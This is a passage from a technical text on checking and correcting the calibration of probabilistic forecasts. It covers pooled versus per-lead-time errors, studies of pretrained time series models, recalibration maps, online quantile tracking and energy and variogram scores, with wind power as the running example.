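| Euro area, rolling mean | 12 months | 0.01 | Weak |

The main benefit of monitoring is that it can detect changes in calibration that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test misses, as it did in the first two rows. The US forecasts were too wide in the 1990s and too narrow in the early 2000s, and these errors largely cancelled in the full histogram. The euro area forecasts seemed calibrated until inflation surged after the pandemic, when they became too narrow.

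The last two rows are harder to interpret. Grob and colleagues plausibly attribute the weak evidence at long lead times to the method's loss of power. But the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent outcomes, so its p-values beyond one month are probably too small. Those rejections may be false positives rather than signs of real errors that the e-values did not detect.

The clearest failures came from Bayesian vector autoregressions, which forecast several economic series together. Their US forecasts were too narrow, and during the 2008–2009 financial crisis their e-values rose to between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁶, depending on the model version and lead time. Grob and colleagues conclude that simpler models often forecast uncertainty more reliably, although several of these also failed one month ahead in the US.

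Very large e-values can depend on very few outcomes. At 12 months, each of the 12 bettors in the euro area had at most 15 forecasts to bet on, and some of these served only to fit the first density. Yet several models produced very large e-values, mostly during the 2021–2022 surge. A single outcome far outside the forecast range can multiply a bettor's fortune many times over if the fitted density rises steeply near 0 and 1. The evidence that those forecasts failed during the surge is strong, but one episode gives little information about how often they would fail in future.

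## Calibration at each lead time and the limits of recalibration

Pooling all lead times before checking calibration can hide large errors, though evaluators are tempted to do it because a year of week-ahead forecasts contains so few independent outcomes. Suppose 98% of outcomes fall below a forecaster's 90% quantile one hour ahead, but only 82% do a week ahead. With equally many forecasts at each lead time, the pooled coverage is exactly 90%. But a grid operator who relies on the week-ahead quantile will see output exceed it 18% of the time instead of the expected 10%.

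A forecaster who uses the same spread at every lead time produces distributions that are too wide for the next hour and too narrow for the next week. Her PIT histogram pooled across lead times can still look nearly flat, because the hump from the short lead times offsets the U-shape from the long ones.

### Pooled, per-lead-time and conditional errors

Let p_h be the coverage of the quantile at level τ when the lead time is h. The evaluator can measure its calibration error in three ways:

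- pooled error: |mean of p_h over all lead times − τ|
- per-lead-time error: the mean of |p_h − τ| over all lead times
- conditional error: the mean of |P(Y ≤ q | q) − τ| over all lead times and forecast values q

The conditional error measures departures from quantile-conditioned calibration. As before, evaluators usually average each error over several levels.

In the example, suppose the week-ahead coverage also depends on the forecast, and that low and high forecasts are equally common.

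| Lead time | Coverage when the forecast quantile is low | Coverage when it is high | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1 week | 70% | 94% | 82% |

The pooled error is zero and the per-lead-time error is 8 percentage points. The conditional error is the average of 8, 8, 20 and 4, or 10 points.

The errors always come in this order, because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Pooling lets errors at different lead times cancel. Calculating the error separately at each lead time prevents this, but errors for low forecasts can still cancel errors for high ones.

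Sampling noise also makes the estimates differ, because each step divides the same data into smaller groups. Some difference between the pooled and per-lead-time errors is therefore normal even for a perfect forecaster.

### Five pretrained models on six datasets

The choice of measure matters when judging pretrained time series models, which are neural networks that learn from large collections of series and then forecast new ones without retraining. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong against two baselines: ARIMA, a classical autoregressive method, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset. The table gives the calibration error over nine levels, pooled over the next 64 steps.

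| Data | One step | 64 steps | Pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1 second | 1 minute | 0.048 to 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Glucose level | 5 minutes | 5 hours | 0.031 to 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Online reviews | 1 hour | 2.7 days | 0.012 to 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales | 1 day | 9 weeks | 0.031 to 0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Crime reports | 1 day | 9 weeks | 0.014 to 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
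| Patents | 1 month | 5 years | 0.154 to 0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

The pretrained models were mostly well calibrated, with intervals that were not consistently too wide or too narrow, except on the patent data, where every method did badly. Calibration usually worsened with the number of steps ahead, but 64 steps can be a minute or five years depending on the dataset, so this trend doesn't show how calibration changes from minutes to a week ahead. Only the glucose and review data have lead times mostly in that range, and neither behaves much like wind power.

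The comparison with ARIMA is weak evidence in the pretrained models' favour. Adler and colleagues also ran all the methods on pure random noise from a fixed normal distribution. ARIMA should forecast that distribution almost perfectly, but its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. This suggests a problem with the baseline's setup, so a well-tuned ARIMA model might have done much better on the real data.

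The study also shows that the weighted quantile loss can reflect point accuracy more than it reflects calibration. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the lowest weighted quantile loss (56.3, against 56.6 for TiRex), although its calibration error was more than four times TiRex's. On the crime data, N-BEATS had the lowest loss, but its calibration error was 0.103, against 0.021 for TiRex.

This is partly because pinball loss changes little when a forecast's spread is wrong. Doubling the standard deviation of a correct normal forecast raises its calibration error from 0 to 0.11, but raises its mean pinball loss over nine quantile levels by only 15%. A modest advantage in point accuracy can offset that increase. Pinball loss is therefore a poor measure of calibration, though this doesn't justify ranking forecasts by calibration error instead.

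### Models that use their own forecasts as input

Many pretrained models can forecast only a limited number of steps at once. In the versions that Adler and colleagues tested, the limit was 64 steps for Chronos-Bolt and 128 for TimesFM, both short of the 168 steps in a week of hourly values. To forecast further ahead, such a model adds its own forecasts to the past values and then forecasts the next block.

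The simplest version adds only the median forecast to the model's input, so the model treats it as an observation. Suppose output follows a random walk and a model forecasts the correct distribution for each of the first 64 hours. At hour 65 it starts again with the spread of a one-hour forecast, although the true standard deviation is about eight times as large. Its 80% interval then contains only about 13% of outcomes. Coverage rises to 64% by hour 128, then drops sharply again at hour 129. An average over all lead times would hide these jumps.

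Two methods carry the uncertainty forward better. In the branching method, the model continues separately from each of its quantile forecasts and merges the results. In the trajectory method, it continues from values drawn at random from its forecast, repeating the process 100 times in this study.

Adler and colleagues tested the trajectory and branching methods on 256-step forecasts, using the four datasets with long enough series. The models were overconfident with both methods, though less so with trajectories. When a model using the branching method forecast only 16 or 32 steps at a time, the coverage of its intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low. Forecasting more steps at a time reduced the problem. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without using their own output as input, showed no clear overconfidence.

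One source of error remains even with trajectories. The models forecast each step in a block separately, so random draws for successive steps ignore the dependence between them. The models then forecast the next block from a jagged path that may look unlike any real record.

### Fourteen models on 55 dataset configurations

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, from November 2026, measured all three errors. Each of its 55 configurations is a dataset at one time step, such as hourly or daily traffic speeds. The table shows mean errors for some of its 14 models.

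| Model | Pooled error | Per-lead-time error | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |
| Mean of all 14 | 0.069 | 0.097 | 0.131 |

The per-lead-time error was on average 40% higher than the pooled error. Some of that difference is sampling noise, and the study doesn't estimate how much. But its bootstrap test detected real differences in coverage between lead times in 82% of the 686 combinations of model and dataset that could be tested.

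Differences between lead times can come from the time of day rather than from forecasts getting worse further ahead. Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle had a pooled error of 0.008 but a per-lead-time error of 0.098. Coverage rose and fell with the time of day, with errors of up to 38 percentage points that cancelled over the 48 hours. Each lead time evidently always fell at the same hour of the day, so the time-of-day effect showed up as a difference between lead times.

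Errors also cancelled between low and high forecasts. In the earlier air pollution example, Moirai-Small's 10% quantile was too high when the model predicted heavy pollution and too low when it predicted clean air. The other main example is Chronos-T5-Small's forecasts of traffic speeds in five-minute steps. 29% of speeds exceeded the model's 90% quantile when it predicted congestion, compared with 4% when it predicted fast traffic. These forecasts were also too extreme, yet their pooled error was only 0.031.

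Longer forecasts made pooling more misleading. The next table covers the 21 configurations that the study tested at three forecast lengths.

| Average number of steps | Pooled error | Per-lead-time error | Error at the worst lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.056 | 0.073 | 0.130 |
| 491 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.260 |
| 737 | 0.097 | 0.144 | 0.297 |

The worst-case column exaggerates the trend a little, because the largest of 737 noisy estimates tends to be higher than the largest of 49.

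These results don't contradict those of Adler and colleagues. TiRex and Chronos-Bolt appear in both studies, and their pooled errors average 0.056 and 0.058 over Adler's six datasets, against about 0.05 for each in the newer study. The two studies agree on the pooled error and draw different conclusions because the newer one also uses stricter measures. It also includes models with much worse calibration, such as Sundial. (Adler and colleagues calculate the error for each series and then average, which stops errors in different series from cancelling, so their measure is slightly stricter than full pooling.)

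For a wind farm forecast, the number of steps matters as well as the time they cover. A week is 7 daily steps, 168 hourly steps or 672 quarter-hourly steps. At hourly or quarter-hourly resolution, a model that is well calibrated over 64 steps may have to use its own forecasts as input long before the end of the week.

### Recalibration by relabelling

If a forecaster's quantiles have the wrong coverage, a user can often correct them without changing the model. For example, if 90% of past outcomes fell below the forecaster's 96% quantile, the user can relabel it as the 90% quantile. Doing this for every level gives a map from the level the user wants to the level the forecaster should supply.

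For example, Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle contained only 77% of outcomes. A recalibration map fitted to earlier forecasts replaced the model's 5% and 95% quantiles with its 2.1% and 97.5% quantiles, which raised coverage to 91%.

With a full density f and CDF F, relabelling gives the new density

f(x) × h(F(x)),

where h is the density of past PIT values. This can correct the shape of a forecast as well as its spread. The PIT values of the normal forecast of the weather front all fall in two narrow ranges. Multiplying by h therefore removes the probability from the gap and recovers the true two-peaked distribution, if there are enough past cases to estimate h. It works here because the true distribution is the same on every such day. The map can't help the unfocused forecaster, whose PIT values are already uniform.

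In theory, a single map can always remove the pooled error if the pooled coverage changes continuously with the level. It can't remove errors of opposite sign at different lead times. In the opening example, choosing a higher or lower quantile moves the coverage an hour ahead and a week ahead in the same direction.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves a limit on what such a map can achieve. At a given level, let A be the excess coverage summed over the lead times where coverage is too high, and B the shortfall summed over those where it is too low. With H lead times, the per-lead-time error is (A + B)/H and the pooled error is |A − B|/H. The difference between them, called the horizon gap in the paper, is therefore 2 min(A, B)/H.

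If the map raises the quantiles, the excess coverage remains at least A, and if it lowers them, the shortfall remains at least B. So the remaining per-lead-time error is at least min(A, B)/H, which is half the horizon gap. Averaging over levels gives the same result for the whole forecast.

In the example, the gap is 8 points, so no single map can reduce the per-lead-time error below 4. If the forecasts and outcomes are normal and the medians are right, the best map replaces the 90% quantile with the original 96.4% quantile. Week-ahead coverage is then exactly 90%, but hour-ahead coverage rises to 99.8%, so the average error is 4.9 points. A user who looked only at pooled coverage would reject this improvement, because the pooled error rises from zero to 4.9 points.

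### How much relabelling helped

The study tested relabelling on the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows. It fitted each map mainly to the earliest 20% of the windows and evaluated it on the rest. Isotonic regression, one of four fitting methods that performed similarly, gave these average reductions.

| Error | Map fitted to the earliest windows | Map fitted to randomly chosen windows |
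|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 37% | 67% |
| Per-lead-time | 19% | 35% |
| Conditional | 15% | 24% |

The gains are smaller under stricter measures, as the theory suggests. The results in the second column can't be achieved in practice, because they use windows from the whole period. But they show that much of the remaining pooled error comes from changes over time, so a recalibration map fitted to last year's forecasts may not suit this year's.

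The averages also hide some failures. With the earlier windows, the per-lead-time error improved in only 62% of model-dataset combinations. The pooled errors of Sundial, TimesFM and the Chronos-T5 models were large and fell by 51% to 62%, while those of the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models fell by only 9% to 24%. For the hourly traffic speeds whose errors varied with the time of day, relabelling raised the per-lead-time error from 0.105 to 0.117.

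Relabelling barely changed how much the error depended on the forecast value. In the pollution example, the difference between the conditional and per-lead-time errors fell from 0.041 to 0.038. A map that applies the same relabelling to every forecast can't lower the quantile on polluted days and raise it on clean ones. The study also includes a constructed case in which every map that removes the pooled error makes the conditional error much worse.

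A recalibration map can be unreliable beyond the levels used to fit it. In a test with four models, an isotonic map fitted to the nine central levels raised the average coverage error of the 1% quantile from 0.077 to 0.103. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve with two parameters, lowered it to 0.039. Isotonic regression did best, with an error of 0.019, when the fit included the extreme levels.

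### Separate maps for each lead time

Using a separate map for each lead time avoids the limit of half the horizon gap, but each map is fitted to less data. Under the earlier straight-line assumption, with maps fitted to a year of hourly forecasts, sampling error alone would put the coverage of the 90% quantile off by an average of about 0.3 percentage points at one hour and 3.3 at a week. These errors average 1.8 points, well below the 4.9 from the best single map.

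Separate maps are less attractive when the calibration errors are small. If the week-ahead coverage were wrong by only 2 points, a separate map would usually make it worse. A compromise is to share a map among neighbouring lead times, or let it change smoothly with lead time. Sharing a map over 24 hours doesn't provide 24 times as much information, because forecasts for neighbouring hours tend to be wrong together. If every forecast is issued at the same hour, a shared map would also mix different times of day.

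Recalibration can quickly run short of data. In *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019) recalibrated forecasts of sea surface temperature in the El Niño region of the Pacific separately for each lead time from 1 to 11 months. After setting aside data to build the original forecasts, they had 394 months left. The PIT values were correlated over more than 15 months, but keeping only every 15th forecast would have left about 26, so they kept every fifth. This gave them 64 training cases per lead time and left 74 months for testing.

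The recalibrated forecasts still had better logarithmic scores, typically by 0.2 to 0.6 bits, with the clearest gains at lead times of about four months or more. The original forecasts were consistently too warm, and even a small sample can reveal a stable bias. But with correlations lasting over 15 months, the 74 test months are equivalent to only about five independent cases, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

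This evidence does not show whether one map or many would work better for wind power. Finding out would require comparing them on the same forecasts, with the maps fitted only to past data. The November 2026 study leaves maps that depend on lead time to future work.

### Correcting quantiles as outcomes arrive

Online methods update the correction after every outcome, so they can adapt when a model's errors change. The quantile tracker, a simple online method, adds an offset to the forecast quantile. With step size η, it raises the offset by ητ when the outcome is above the corrected quantile and lowers it by η(1 − τ) otherwise. For a 90% quantile and a step size of 0.01 of capacity, the offset rises by 0.009 or falls by 0.001, and these changes cancel out when 10% of outcomes are above the corrected quantile.

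Adding up all the changes over T forecasts gives

coverage − τ = (first offset − last offset)/(ηT).

Wind power is bounded, so the offset can't drift far and the coverage must approach τ in the long run, however the weather or the model changes. But a small step can take a long time to work. Starting from zero, a step of 0.01 guarantees coverage within 1.2 points of the target after a year of hourly forecasts one hour ahead, but only within 28 points after a year of daily ones. A step of 0.1 guarantees 3 points for daily forecasts, at the cost of raising the quantile by 9% of capacity after every miss. (These are worst cases, and actual errors are usually smaller.)

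Tracking each level separately often makes the quantiles cross. In the COVID-19 death forecasts studied by Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, this happened at 87% of time steps on average. Sorting the quantiles afterwards can break the coverage guarantee, because the tracker is updated according to whether outcomes fell at or below the unsorted quantiles, not the published ones. Ding et al. instead keep hidden offsets that may cross, use isotonic regression to put the published quantiles in order, and update the offsets according to whether outcomes fell at or below the published quantiles. They prove that this gives the correct long-run coverage at every level.

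A longer lead time delays the feedback. A forecaster who issues a week-ahead forecast every hour issues 167 more before the outcome of the first arrives. The method still works, but part of the bound on its coverage error grows with the square root of the delay. For week-ahead forecasts, that part is about 18 times as large as for forecasts one hour ahead.

Ding and colleagues applied the method to forecasts for 264 wind and 226 solar sites in Texas in 2018, issued at noon for each hour of the next day. They ran a separate correction for each of six hours. The raw wind forecasts were generally too high, and the raw solar forecasts were too narrow. The correction brought coverage close to the nominal levels and never raised the average pinball loss substantially. It also improved the calibration of 15 teams' COVID-19 forecasts at each lead time from one to four weeks.

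Running the correction separately for each hour of the day could also fix time-of-day errors like those in the Seattle traffic forecasts. But the guarantee covers only long-run frequencies. In the earlier example, the 10% quantile was too low in calm weather and too high in windy weather, but its average coverage was already correct, so the tracker would make no lasting change to the offset. Fixing that error requires a correction that also depends on the forecast or the weather.

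### Scores for whole paths

A forecast can be perfectly calibrated at every lead time and still describe unrealistic paths. Suppose a front is certain to arrive between 13:00 and 16:00, with an equal chance in each hour, and output jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when it arrives. Output is then high at 14:00 with probability 1/3 and at 15:00 with probability 2/3. One forecaster gives each possible path its correct probability. Another uses the same probabilities for each hour but treats the hours as independent.

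| Output at 14:00 and 15:00 | Correct paths | Independent hours |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Low, high | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| High, high | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| High, low | 0 | 1/9 |

Both forecasters get the same CRPS, pinball loss and PIT values at each hour. But the second puts the chance of a ramp (a rapid change in output) between 14:00 and 15:00 at 56% instead of 33%, and gives some probability to a drop that can't happen. A grid operator who needs reserves for both hours and uses the second forecast would put the chance of low output throughout at 22%, when it is 33%.

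The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast paths and y is the observed path, it is

E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all lead times. It is strictly proper and works directly on ensembles. For the two hours in the example, its expected value is 0.303 for the correct paths and 0.315 for the independent hours, a difference of 4%.

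The variogram score looks only at differences between pairs of hours. In its simplest form, each pair i and j contributes

(E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ| − |yᵢ − yⱼ|)²,

and the evaluator can give some pairs more weight than others. Its expected value is 0.142 for the correct paths and 0.174 for the independent hours, a difference of 22%. The larger percentage doesn't make the error easier to detect here, because the variogram score differences also vary more from case to case.

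The energy score becomes less useful for assessing dependence as the number of lead times grows. Pic and colleagues cite studies showing that it responds more to errors in the mean than to errors in the dependence between values, and that it distinguishes forecasts less well as the number of values grows. The variogram score targets the dependence but misses an error that is the same at every hour, because adding 0.05 to every value leaves the differences between values unchanged. The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, so an evaluator should use it alongside the CRPS at each lead time.

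Timing errors can also make a vague forecast look better than a realistic one. Suppose a forecaster predicts a one-hour burst of output at 14:00, but it comes at 15:00. She is wrong at both hours, while a colleague who predicted no burst is wrong only at 15:00. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. If an hour's delay doesn't matter to the user, the evaluator can instead score forecasts of the highest output within a window of several hours, calculating it the same way for the forecast paths and the observed one. The CRPS remains proper for that maximum, and the forecaster who predicted the burst gets credit for it.
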